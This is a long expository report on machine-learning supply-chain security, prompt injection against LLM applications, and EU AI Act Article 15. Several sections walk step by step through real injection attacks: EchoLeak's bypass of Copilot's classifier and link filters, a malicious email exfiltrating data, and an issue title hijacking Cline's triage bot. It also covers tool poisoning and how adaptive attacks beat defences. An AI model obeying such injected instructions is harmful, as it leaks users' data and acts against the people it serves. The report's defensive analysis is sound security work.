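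Using safetensors instead of pickle slows saving only slightly and makes loading faster. *Anatomy of a Data Pipeline in Deep Learning Training* (2026) compared the two formats on 11 models and reports that safetensors files loaded 1.24 to 1.87 times faster. Pickle was faster at saving models of about 1 GiB or more, but the largest difference was under eight seconds, for an 18 GiB file.

Several measurements show how common pickle remained:

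| Share using pickle | What the figure covers |
|---|---|
| 80% | Openly shared models in 2023, an estimate cited in *PickleFuzzer* (2026) |
| 44.9% | Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads in March 2025 (Kellas and colleagues) |
| 9.3% | Hugging Face repositories created from July 2025 to June 2026 with more than 1,000 monthly downloads (Qin and colleagues) |

The 2025 count includes old repositories and the 2026 count only new ones, so the last two figures do not show that pickle use fell by four-fifths in about a year. They suggest that most people who publish a popular new model now avoid pickle, while older files stay online. Some new repositories from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM still contain pickle files.

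Repositories containing pickle files had 2.1 billion monthly downloads in March 2025. About 400 million of these were from repositories with pickle alone. The other 1.7 billion or so were from repositories that also offered safetensors, and the download figures don't show which file people loaded.

A shared model can still run code even if it avoids pickle. Some new designs need their own Python code, which the developer publishes alongside the model's weights. Siddiq and colleagues found such code in 36,697 Hugging Face repositories, or 1.74 percent. Users normally have to agree before it runs, but Mascellino (2026), in *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, reported three flaws in the popular Diffusers library that let a malicious repository get around this safeguard.

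Attackers have also hidden malware in files that use GGUF, a data format popular for running language models on personal computers. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on the site and found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads in total. In the main campaign, the attacker hid a Windows program at the end of the files, and later changed the template that formats users' prompts so that the model would print a command for unpacking the program. The attack worked only if someone or something ran the command after the file was loaded, so downloads are not a count of victims.

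### What a signature proves

A digital signature lets users check who published a file and whether anyone has changed it since. The Open Source Security Foundation has a standard for signing models, and NVIDIA has used it for all the models it publishes in its own catalogue, according to a July 2025 company post cited in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026).

A signature helps only if someone checks it. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) describes signature checking at download as still manual. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) says that publishers often sign only some files, such as the weights, and rarely sign a whole release on open sites. That could allow an attack through a separate template file even if the signature on the weights was valid.

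Signing a model also takes more work than signing most software. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) points out that a model can exceed a terabyte, and that developers have to sign it again after each round of further training or compression.

### Weaknesses in the surrounding code

Teams also write code that loads data, trains models and tests them. In *Shifting Left for Machine Learning*, Bhuiyan, Prowell and colleagues looked for security weaknesses in 278 open-source projects that use supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. They chose active projects written mostly in Python with at least ten contributors: 109 from GitHub, 66 from GitLab and 103 from ModelZoo, a collection of models. They ran Bandit, a free static analysis tool, on all 36,022 Python scripts, removed what they judged to be false alarms, and matched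 the remaining alerts to a standard catalogue of weaknesses.

This left 3,964 weaknesses of 22 types, in about 8 percent of the scripts. The most common type, with 1,328 cases, was "use of potentially dangerous function", such as a call that loads a pickle file. The second most common, with 551 cases, could let an attacker insert system commands.

The total overstates the danger. Bhuiyan and colleagues counted every potentially dangerous function without checking whether the code used it safely, so a script that loads a pickle file its own team has just made counts too. They also counted each of 110 hard-coded passwords twice, under two types. One of their password examples looks like a real secret key, but another is only a standard placeholder for unknown words in language processing. Another 509 cases involve random numbers too predictable for cryptography, but the example given only uses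 them to pick colours.

Even with these errors, the study shows that a team needs little research to get started. Bandit is free and runs in minutes, and a reviewer can quickly dismiss the warnings about random colours. A password in published code or a command built from untrusted input is worth fixing whether or not the project contains a model.

In *Security Risks and Best Practices of MLOps*, Calefato, Lanubile and Quaranta (2024) reviewed advice on securing MLOps, the work of putting models into use and keeping them running. They found only 13 suitable sources, 12 practitioner articles and one academic source, and drew 15 risks and 27 practices from them. They concluded that some risks are common to all software and have established remedies, while others are specific to machine learning and mostly concern data and models.

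Vulnerable software packages and code injection are ordinary risks, whereas poisoned training data and model theft are specific to machine learning. Access controls and activity logs are ordinary measures, but they also make it harder to poison data or steal a model. Adversarial training is one of the 27 practices, and only two of the 13 sources recommend it.

### Two attacks on LiteLLM

Attackers compromised LiteLLM twice in 2026. LiteLLM is a Python package that gives programs a single way to use more than 100 language models. A LiteLLM server can hold a company's access keys for several AI providers, so breaking into one server can expose all of those keys.

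The March attack began with Trivy, a tool that checks software for known vulnerabilities. Akamai reports that attackers exploited a badly configured automatic process in Trivy's code repository to steal an access token, which works like a password for programs. They used the token three weeks later, on 19 March. PyPI, the site that distributes most Python packages, says in its *Incident Report* (2026) that the compromised Trivy software then exposed another token, which let the attackers publish malicious versions of LiteLLM.

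Two malicious versions of LiteLLM appeared on PyPI on 24 March, according to Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026). One ran its code every time Python started, even in programs that did not use LiteLLM (Schneier on Security, *Python Supply-Chain Compromise*, 2026). The code stole passwords and keys. According to Trend Micro, a bug made the malware start endless copies of itself, and engineers discovered the attack when their computers crashed. PyPI then quarantined the package. In August, Ofonagoro reported in *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (2026) that malicious releases may have exposed the credentials of more than 2,500 organisations.

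LiteLLM's developers rebuilt their release process and moved it to a separate repository, according to a summary on a Korean PyTorch forum, *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026). Seven months later, an attacker used that process to publish another malicious version. Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, gives the company's account:

1. On 27 May, someone at LiteLLM accidentally published a file containing the master key to an internal tool. Staff soon noticed, removed the file and listed its keys for cancellation, but nobody cancelled the master key.
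2. On 10 October, the attacker used the key to enter the tool and took a token that belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation. The tool only needed to propose code changes, but the token gave control of every repository.
3. The attacker stole two engineers' tokens as well, then tried to make the release process fetch code from a malicious repository. Approval rules blocked the change, so the attacker used the owner's token to switch them off.
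4. Releases normally needed approval from an account tied to a device in the office. LiteLLM had relaxed this rule that week so that it could publish fixes faster. The attacker started the release as one engineer and approved it as the other.
5. The malicious version appeared on 21 October at about 11:40 UTC. LiteLLM noticed shortly before 13:00, froze the release on PyPI by 13:23 and removed the last copies elsewhere by 14:20.

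*Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* (Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the malware again stole credentials with code that ran when Python started. LiteLLM removed all but one member from its GitHub organisation and began replacing all its keys and tokens. Affected users had to delete the malicious files and replace every secret that the infected computer could access.

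LiteLLM's own release process had signed the malicious version, so checking the signature would not have protected anyone. Cancelling one key in May would have closed the attacker's route. Neither attack involved a model's weights or predictions. After the March attack, Schneier wrote of "a lot of really boring things we need to do", such as keeping lists of software components and signing releases.

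### Why a cheap fix spread slowly

Safetensors was free, loaded faster than pickle and came with an automatic converter. Anyone could run the converter on a public model, and it would send the model's owner a request to add the new file. Casey, Damian and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions*, found that owners had accepted only 13.9 percent of these requests and that 83.5 percent were still open. The acceptance rate rose from 12.7 percent in 2023 to 30.6 percent in 2024. Requests from Hugging Face's own staff succeeded 93 percent of the time.

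Some owners had practical reasons to hesitate. In the few requests that drew real discussion, developers wanted to check that the converted model still behaved the same, and some reported corrupted files or worse results. In February 2024, security researchers showed that an attacker could hijack the conversion service, because it had to load the unsafe file to convert it. Many other owners may never have seen the request, since a stranger could have made it for a model they had abandoned.

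Incentives probably mattered too. An owner who converts a model has to test it and deal with complaints if something breaks, while the people who download it get most of the protection. One developer told others that safetensors was more about faster loading than precaution.

Casey and colleagues found that 98.7 percent of the repositories that had adopted safetensors also kept their old PyTorch files. This keeps older programs working, but someone can still load the unsafe version.

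Weak research cannot explain this delay, because the fix worked and required no knowledge of attacks on models. Serban and colleagues' 2021 survey came before safetensors, but teams could already have avoided pickle files from strangers, run a tool like Bandit and cancelled leaked keys. Any of these would have counted towards the survey's security practice.

Serban and Visser's other explanation, the lack of an off-the-shelf solution, fits the evidence better. Pickle is now uncommon in popular new repositories, whose developers can choose a safe format from the start, but it persists where an owner has to convert and test an old model. If that pattern holds for defences against evasion or poisoning, researchers who publish a better method will also need someone to build it into the libraries that teams already use.

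## Prompt injection in applications built on language models

A language model receives its instructions and its data as one stream of text, so anyone who can add to the data can also try to add instructions. This attack is called prompt injection, and an attacker can write it in plain English. A safer file format can stop a downloaded model from running an attacker's code, but no such format exists for the text that a language model reads. Researchers have broken most defences that rely on the model to resist prompt injection. Defences that limit what the application can do have held up better, but they make the application less useful.

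### A stranger's email

Suppose the bank gives its fraud investigators an email assistant. The assistant is an agent, meaning a language model connected to tools that software runs whenever the model requests them. An attack on it could go like this:

1. The bank's developers write the system prompt, a set of standing instructions. It says that the model helps staff with their mail and can search the mailbox, read messages and send them.
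2. An investigator asks for a summary of the morning's mail.
3. The model requests the new messages, and the software adds their text to the system prompt and the investigator's request.
4. One message is from a thief. Under a polite enquiry, the thief has written that company policy requires the latest list of blocked cards to go to a certain outside address before anyone summarises the mail.
5. The model works out its next step from all of this text together. It may take the thief's sentence for part of the job, search for the list and request the sending tool.
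6. The software checks that the investigator has permission to send mail, finds that this is so, and sends the list.

An attacker can steal information through prompt injection without a password, malware or a copy of the model. The term comes from SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types database commands into a form. Programmers can prevent that attack because database commands have a strict syntax, which lets software separate them from data. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) points out that ordinary language has no such structure to check.

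Prompt injection differs from the small changes that fool image classifiers because an attacker can write a whole email and has no reason to keep the change small. Gradients are also less useful, since an attacker can't change a word by 3 percent the way they can brighten a pixel by 3 percent. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) describe a well-known gradient attack on language models that takes 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512 queries each) to find a string of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words). They call current gradient attacks on text unreliable and report that skilled people routinely do better by trial and error. With images, by contrast, a simple algorithm finds adversarial examples far better than any person could.

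Whether a sentence is an attack or a legitimate request depends on the context, unlike the correct label for a photograph of a truck, which is the same for every viewer. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document containing an instruction to send the completed report to the address below. An assistant asked to summarize the document should not send anything, but one asked to carry out the document's instructions should send the report. A filter that sees only the document can't distinguish between these cases.

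### EchoLeak, from discovery to repair

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their emails and files. In January 2025, researchers at the company Aim Security found a way to steal that data by sending an employee one email. Copilot could not send mail, so they had to find another way to get the data out. Reddy and Gujral reconstruct the attack, which became known as EchoLeak:

1. The researchers worded the email as an ordinary business request to the recipient, which got it past Microsoft's classifier for injected instructions. They also included an instruction not to mention the email in any answer.
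2. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, the software retrieved the email along with confidential material.
3. Following the email, Copilot put the most sensitive details into a web address in its answer. Microsoft's software removed ordinary links to outside sites but missed a less common format that puts the address on a separate line.
4. A link works only if someone clicks it, so the researchers had Copilot present the address as the location of an image. The employee's program loads images automatically.
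5. The program refused images from unapproved sites. However, the approved list included a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any address on request, and the stolen data left through it.

Aim Security reported the flaw privately. Microsoft had begun repairs by April, finished them on its own servers in May, and published an advisory on 11 June. Customers did not have to do anything, and Microsoft knew of no attacks on them. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5.

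Copilot had several layers of protection, as Facebook's spam filter does, but the researchers bypassed each one. The last three steps exploited ordinary mistakes in web software. A complete link filter or a stricter list of approved sites would have stopped the automatic leak, even if the model followed every instruction from an outsider.

Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of someone "weaponizing" prompt injection to steal data from a product in use. That is generous, since the only known thefts were the researchers' own tests. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier flaw of this kind in Copilot, which Microsoft learned of in February 2024 and fixed in July. An email could make Copilot hide data from the inbox in a link, and the attacker received the data if the user clicked it. Microsoft closed that route, but the model still followed instructions in emails, so other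 researchers could still exploit it.

*Compositional Threat Analysis* also describes ShadowLeak, a similar flaw in the Deep Research feature of OpenAI's ChatGPT. Deep Research could read a user's Gmail and browse the web, so hidden text in an email could make it look up private information and send it to an attacker by visiting a web address that contained it. The request came from OpenAI's servers rather than the user's computer, so an employer monitoring its own network might not have seen it. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August.

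### Confirmed attacks in 2026

In February 2026, someone used prompt injection as part of an attack on Cline, an open-source coding assistant. Cline's maintainers used a bot to sort bug reports on GitHub. The bot ran Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, whenever anyone opened a report, and it had permission to run commands (Willison, 2026). The report's title went straight into the prompt, so an attacker could write a title that looked like an error message but contained an instruction to install a package, which could run any code its author chose.

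The security researcher Adnan Khan tried to warn the maintainers about the flaw. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, a timeline of the case, dates his last unanswered email to 7 February. Khan published the flaw two days later, and the maintainers merged a fix about 30 minutes after that.

Even after the fix, an unknown person used a stolen token on 17 February to publish an altered version of Cline on npm, the main site for JavaScript packages. The sorting bot had no access to that token. According to Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026), the attacker combined prompt injection, weaknesses in how Cline handled credentials, and tampering with GitHub's cache, where automated jobs keep files for reuse.

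The altered version installed OpenClaw, a legitimate AI agent, on the user's computer without asking. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) says that nothing else in the package had changed and that the altered version was available for about eight hours. *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports about 4,000 downloads, although not every download is a new victim, because automated systems download packages too. Cline revoked the token only after the attack, and LiteLLM made a similar mistake with its master key. In both cases, the credential still worked after the problem was known.

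In another campaign that month, attackers used coding assistants to steal developers' keys. Field Effect's *Typosquatting campaign targets npm, CI pipelines, and AI‑driven development* (2026) reports at least 19 malicious npm packages with names resembling those of popular tools. Endor Labs found that the malware added a malicious tool server to assistants such as Claude Code and Cursor, then used prompt injection to get the keys. The attackers gained access when victims installed the malware, and prompt injection gave them an extra way to steal.

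There is still little public evidence of harm from prompt injection compared with the attention it receives. Constantin reports in *AI agent security* (2026) that four research teams broke AI agents within ten days in July, but these were demonstrations. Underhill writes in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) that criminals are developing tools for such attacks, which is a sign of interest but doesn't show how many victims there have been. Lists of incidents can also mislead. One 2026 paper on defences lists the leak of 1.5 million access tokens from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, as an example of leaked prompts, but the report it cites is about an exposed database.

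### Training, marking and filtering

Many defences try to make the model ignore injected instructions. "Spotlighting" marks the untrusted text so that the model can recognise it, and "prompt sandwiching" repeats the user's request after that text. When Nasr and colleagues tested both with a fixed set of known attacks, as few as 1 percent succeeded. They then used a language model to rewrite the attacks repeatedly, keeping the versions that worked best, and more than 95 percent succeeded. Participants in an online contest with over 500 entrants also found 265 successful attacks on spotlighting and 178 on sandwiching.

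One of the winning attacks presented the malicious task as a compulsory step before the user's own request. Repeating the request does not stop this attack, because the model treats the malicious task as part of the request. The researchers broke 12 defences in all, including some against jailbreaks, in which users try to get forbidden answers. Attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defences, though most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero. Defences for image classifiers had failed in much the same way once someone designed an attack for them.

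Training has recently produced better results. *SecOPD* (Peng, Lian and colleagues, 2026) has a model respond to documents containing injected instructions, then scores each word of the response by how likely the original model would have been to write it without the injection. This teaches the model to avoid the words that follow the injection without discouraging the rest of the response. When an attacking model trained specifically to break the defence had ten attempts at each test case, the defence failed on 9.0 percent of cases. Meta-SecAlign, the best earlier method, failed on 94.0 percent.

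Meta-SecAlign had failed on only 5.5 percent under a simpler adaptive attack, so testing with that attack alone would have made it look nearly safe. SecOPD's 9.0 percent failure rate may also rise when other researchers attack it. Even if it doesn't, a thief can send the bank's investigators a hundred different emails and needs only one to work.

The newest commercial models resist known attacks well without any added defence. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran 949 attacks on each of five models. Of these attacks, 36.1 percent succeeded against GPT-4.1 and 24.6 percent against Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 1.5 percent succeeded against Claude Fable 5 and none against GPT-5.5. They warn that this result does not mean GPT-5.5 is immune, since a large public competition produced successful attacks on every leading model it tested.

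Zorz (2026) reports in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that training on more collected attacks made agents easier to hijack, and that a large collection may contain the same attack many times over.

Filters that inspect text before it reaches the model force a different choice. Maiorano (2026), in *Evaluating Prompt Injection Defenses for Educational LLM Tutors*, compared filters for a programming tutor whose students try to extract full solutions. The test used 369 attacks and 111 honest questions, all artificial:

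| Filter | Attacks missed | Honest questions blocked | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeMo Guardrails | 0% | 16.22% | About 1.5 seconds |
| Prompt Guard | 38.48% | 3.60% | – |
| Maiorano's own | 46.34% | 0% | 2.5 milliseconds |

A school might accept the third filter, because the only harm when a student gets past it is that the student learns less. The bank could not accept a filter that lets nearly half of all attacks through, but an assistant that refused one in six legitimate emails would not be much use either. The test also used a fixed set of attacks, so NeMo's 0 percent doesn't show how it would perform against an attacker who had studied it.

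### Six ways to limit the application

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues took a different approach in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025). They assume that attackers will sometimes fool the model. Once an agent has read untrusted text, they write, it must be "impossible for that input to trigger any consequential actions". They give six designs that come close to this:

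| Design | How it works | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | It can do only what the developers foresaw |
| Plan, then execute | The model lists its actions before it reads any untrusted data | The data can still change what a message says |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns something simple, such as yes or no | A malicious document can get itself misclassified |
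| Dual model | One model has tools but never sees untrusted text; another reads the text but has no tools | An attacker can still distort the second model's output |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a complete program before anything reads the data | The same as for a plan |
| Context minimisation | The software deletes the user's words before the model writes its answer | It guards against malicious requests more than malicious documents |

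Map-reduce limits the damage from prompt injection by placing a small restriction on the model that reads untrusted files. Suppose a user wants to send this month's invoices to the accounts department. A model without tools reads each file separately and answers only whether it is an invoice. An attacker who writes instructions in a file can, at worst, cause that one file to be sent to accounts by mistake.

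### A plan the email cannot change

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, combines the dual model with the program written in advance. Suppose the investigator asks the assistant to find the phone number in Anna Berg's latest email and send it to a colleague, Tom.

1. A planning model sees the request and a description of the tools, but no emails. It writes a short Python program: get the latest email from Anna Berg, extract a phone number, send the number to Tom.
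2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It passes the email to a reading model that has no tools.
3. The reading model returns a phone number. The interpreter stores it with a label saying where it came from, and the planning model never sees it.
4. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks the bank's rules, such as who may receive information from this mailbox.

If the email also contains an instruction to send out the list of blocked cards, the reading model may well be fooled, but it can't send anything, and the program has no step that sends the list. The design protects the assistant's actions but doesn't ensure that its answers are true. The thief can still make the reading model return a false phone number, and Tom might then ring the thief.

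The assistant also loses some of its abilities:

| Request | With a plan fixed in advance |
|---|---|
| Summarise this morning's mail | Possible, though a sender can distort the summary |
| Tell my regular contacts that I'm away next week | Possible if the program can repeat a step for each contact it finds |
| Reply with the information this sender wants, using my recent emails | Possible but risky, because the sender influences what the assistant looks up and puts in the reply |
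| Follow the steps in the IT department's email | Not possible, because the steps are in the email |
| Go through my inbox and deal with everything | Not possible, because the assistant must read each email to know what to do |

Developers can recover part of the last task by listing the possible actions in advance. For example, the program could forward any email about a lost card to the card team. A thief could still trigger that action by mentioning a lost card, but could not add a new action.

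Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expected little loss for most uses of an email assistant, because the choice of actions should rarely depend on what strangers write. That seems right for narrow requests like the first two, but not for dealing with the whole inbox, which is probably what a busy investigator would most like to hand over.

The application can instead ask the user to confirm each action, which keeps all five tasks. This works best on a desktop, where the investigator can read the message before it goes out, and much less well through a voice assistant. Even a careful reader can miss data that an attacker has hidden in a reply using invisible characters.

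### What CaMeL costs and where it stops

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's performance on ordinary tasks as comparable to that of an unprotected agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues measured a larger loss on 112 tasks about industrial equipment, in which a main agent passed work to four specialised ones. Adding CaMeL to each agent lowered the task completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

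Most failures happened because the program was completed before any data was read. In some tasks, the need for another step became clear only after a tool returned its result. In others, an agent couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for different dates, and the program continued as if the dates were correct. The researchers also had to write down the exact format of every tool's output, because the planning model needs it in advance. They consider this a modest, one-time job.

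On a separate set of tasks with attacks, CaMeL cut the average attack success rate from 12.9 to 0.2 percent. Nearly all the improvement came from GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Fable 5 went from 1.5 percent to zero, and GPT-5.5 was already at zero. A team using a recent model would complete noticeably fewer tasks in order to stop attacks that, in this test, already failed almost every time. However, the test used fixed attacks, and Nasr and colleagues showed how little such tests can reveal. CaMeL's protection does not depend on how cleverly someone words an email. That may justify a 13-point drop in completed tasks for an assistant that can access a list of blocked cards, but probably not for one that answers questions about opening hours.

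The remaining 0.2 percent came from a gap between agents. In one demonstration, the user asked for a summary of job applicants' details to be sent to a colleague on Slack, a workplace chat service. One agent fetched the details from a database, the main agent had them summarised, and a third agent received the summary with an instruction to send it. The database contained an injected instruction to email the details to an outsider. CaMeL kept the injected instruction away from the first two agents' planning models, but the third agent's planning model treated the whole message, including the summary, as a request from its user. The third agent then sent the details to both the colleague and the outsider.

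Peters-Gill and colleagues closed this gap by making agents pass instructions and data separately. No attack in their test succeeded after this change, and completion of equipment tasks fell by only another 3.2 points on average. They also proved that the problem is general. Under mild assumptions, any system with more than one agent and a tool that returns untrusted data will have some request that lets the data change the plan, even if each agent is secure on its own.

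Some attacks don't need to change the plan. Chang and colleagues describe an invoice with hidden text that makes the assistant report a total of $50 instead of $500. They also describe a demonstration against Copilot in which a document about Albert Einstein planted a lasting instruction in the assistant's memory. An application that treats its memory as trusted would later read that instruction as if the user had written it. CaMeL can block some data theft with rules about who may receive which data, but somebody has to write those rules, and Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL without any. In some programs, CaMeL's interpreter can also lose track of where a value came from, so the existing software does not yet fully provide the security intended in the design.

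### Twenty thousand attacks on nine configurations

A simpler way to limit an application is to check its output. Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) tested this in April with more than 20,000 attacks in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*. They put three secrets, including an access token, into a system prompt and had a second language model try to extract them. The attacking model sent ten messages a round for up to 500 rounds, building on whatever had partly worked.

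The table shows when each defence first gave way almost completely, which usually meant revealing all three secrets:

| Defence | Round of the first major leak |
|---|---|
| Filtering the user's messages | 39 |
| Rules in the prompt, such as never revealing credentials | 49 |
| Marking the user's text as data | 84 |
| Telling the model which instructions have priority | 247 |
| Security rules at both ends of the prompt | 277 |
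| Output filter | None in 500 |
| All defences together | None in 500 |

The output filter is ordinary code that blocks any answer containing text from the system prompt. It prevented leaks in all 15,000 attacks against it, whether used alone or with the other defences. When the other defences were used without it, 23 of 5,000 attacks caused leaks, all minor.

Defences often failed suddenly. The prompt with security rules at both ends had leaked only a small fragment of its instructions after 25 rounds, so a short test would have suggested that the defence worked.

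The count of zero leaks is weaker evidence than it appears, because the filter and the count relied on much the same test. The researchers counted a leak only if the answer contained the assistant's name or the exact text of a secret or the prompt, and the filter blocked answers using a similar comparison. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that a secret spelled out letter by letter, or in a simple code, could have passed the filter and gone uncounted. Six of the seven authors work for Swept AI, which sells security testing for AI systems, and the paper recommends the company's tools by name.

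The underlying advice is still sound, because code can enforce a rule that no message can override. But developers must specify exactly what the filter should look for, which is easy with three secrets and much harder with a mailbox, where almost any sentence might be confidential. For the email assistant, a rule that blocks all outside images and links in answers would be more practical, and it would have stopped EchoLeak. Deep and colleagues themselves suggest keeping secrets out of system prompts, which is the best solution for those secrets.

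### Coding tools and what vendors have deployed

Coding assistants are hard to protect from prompt injection because they read files from strangers and can run commands. *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) examines seven development tools that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to other software. It focuses on tool poisoning, in which an attacker hides instructions in the description of a tool the model can call. For instance, the description might include an instruction to read out the user's private key before returning any result.

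| Tool | Risk | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop | Low to medium | Classifiers, trained resistance, limits on extensions, permission for tool calls |
| Claude Code | Low to medium | Visible reasoning, warnings about risky commands |
| Gemini CLI | Medium | Cleaning of inputs, confirmation of commands, limits on chains of actions |
| Cursor | Medium to high | Approval of terminal commands |
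| Continue | Medium to high | Instructions in the prompt, adjustable approval settings |
| Cline | High | Instructions in the prompt, adjustable approval settings |
| Langflow | Low to high | Separation of components, filters that users can add |

The ratings are judgements based largely on published reports, so a popular, widely studied tool may look worse than an obscure one. In the researchers' own tests, Claude Desktop had strong protection, while Cursor was highly susceptible to hidden parameters and unauthorised tool calls. Cursor prompts the user for approval before it runs a terminal command, but people who must approve dozens of commands tend to stop reading them.

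How a team sets up a tool can matter more than the tool's risk rating. Claude Code has a fairly low risk rating, mainly because a developer sees each command before it runs. Cline's sorting bot also ran Claude Code, but it had advance permission to run commands and nobody was monitoring it.

Research and practice are closer on prompt injection than in most of the earlier cases. Staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind helped write *The Attacker Moves Second*. Members of Microsoft's security response team helped write the study by Chang and colleagues, which covers six documented attacks on real products. After EchoLeak, Microsoft began removing the exploited link format and embedded images from incoming messages, and reportedly added options to exclude outside emails from Copilot in some settings.

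Researchers' tests do not yet fully cover the range of possible attacks. Chang and colleagues examined nine collections of test attacks and found that most attacks were visible, in plain language and complete in a single message. Hidden instructions, attacks split over several pages and attacks on an agent's memory were rare outside a few specialised collections. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) likewise describes adaptive testing of defences for web-browsing agents as limited in scope.

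Vendors have mostly deployed classifiers, warnings, approval prompts and restricted environments. None of the safeguards that Huang and colleagues list for the seven tools commits the model to a plan before it reads untrusted text. This is understandable for a coding assistant, which has to read an error message before it can decide what to try next. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues match only one of the six designs, the dual model, to software engineering.

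That justification doesn't apply to simpler jobs. Sorting bug reports mostly means choosing a label from a list, which is what the action selector is for. If Cline's bot had worked that way, an attacker could at worst have used a title to get a bug report mislabeled.

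## The security duty in the EU AI Act

The companies in the earlier cases mostly decided for themselves how well to protect their machine learning systems. The EU's AI Act, a 2024 regulation, gives makers of "high-risk" AI systems less choice, because Article 15 obliges them to defend against attacks on models. The duty's effects should eventually show whether Serban and colleagues were right that legislation raises adoption, but EU legislators have postponed the duty until December 2027 at the earliest, partly because the technical standards explaining it were not ready.

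### Which systems Article 15 covers

A system can be high-risk in two ways. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, such as recruitment, education, credit scoring and law enforcement. Annex I lists EU laws on products such as medical devices, lifts and toys. An AI system used as a safety component of one of these products is high-risk if the product needs an outside assessment.

Most of the systems in the earlier cases are on neither list, because the legislators selected systems by how much a wrong decision could hurt someone rather than how often people attack them. Annex III covers software that assesses people's creditworthiness but excludes software that detects financial fraud, so it includes the bank's credit model but not its card fraud filter. It does not mention spam filters or file classifiers. The Act's introduction says that components used only for cybersecurity are not safety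 components, which normally rules out network intrusion detectors.

### What the article requires

The European Commission's *Article 15* page gives the full text. High-risk systems must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Paragraph 4, on robustness, concerns errors and faults. It mentions backup plans and the danger that a system will learn from its own biased outputs, but not attackers. Those come in paragraph 5, on cybersecurity, which names five problems:

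- data poisoning
- model poisoning, meaning tampering with pre-trained components
- adversarial examples, or model evasion
- confidentiality attacks
- model flaws

Most of what researchers call robustness therefore counts as cybersecurity in the Act. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al., 2025) tries to connect researchers' terms with the Act's and identify shortcomings in the provisions. If a company assigns paragraph 4 to its data scientists and paragraph 5 to its IT security department, each group could easily think the other is protecting the model.

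Paragraph 5 requires systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance, but it qualifies this duty in two ways. Technical solutions must be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks", and they need to include measures against the five named problems only "where appropriate". The law firm Lewis Silkin sees an element of proportionality in this wording. The company with its own clinical studies could reasonably do little about poisoning, but one that accepts files from the public would have trouble justifying doing little about evasion.

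The words "unauthorised third parties" may also cause disputes. A job applicant has permission to upload a CV, though presumably not to manipulate the ranking with it. The labellers who sabotaged training data worked for a partner company, and a court might have to decide whether they were third parties.

### The postponement

The original date for most high-risk duties was 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed it a few days beforehand. These dates now matter most for security:

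| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of companies that provide general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties, including by fines |
| 2 December 2027 | Article 15 for the uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | Article 15 for products under Annex I |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

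The Omnibus also removed machinery from the products that Article 15 applies to directly. The Commission must add matching requirements to the machinery rules by August 2028.

Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt from the duty unless their design changes significantly or they are intended for public authorities. A company that sells the first copy of a recruitment system in November 2027 can keep selling it with the same design for years without meeting Article 15. It might put off a redesign that would make the system safer, because a significant change would make all the high-risk requirements apply.

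### Standards that arrive late

An engineer can't test whether a system is "appropriately" secure, so the Act relies on harmonised standards to make the duty concrete. These are European standards that the Commission has requested and listed in the EU's Official Journal. Using one is voluntary, but it gives the provider (whoever develops a system and sells it under their own name) a presumption of conformity, which means authorities start by assuming that the system meets the requirements the standard covers.

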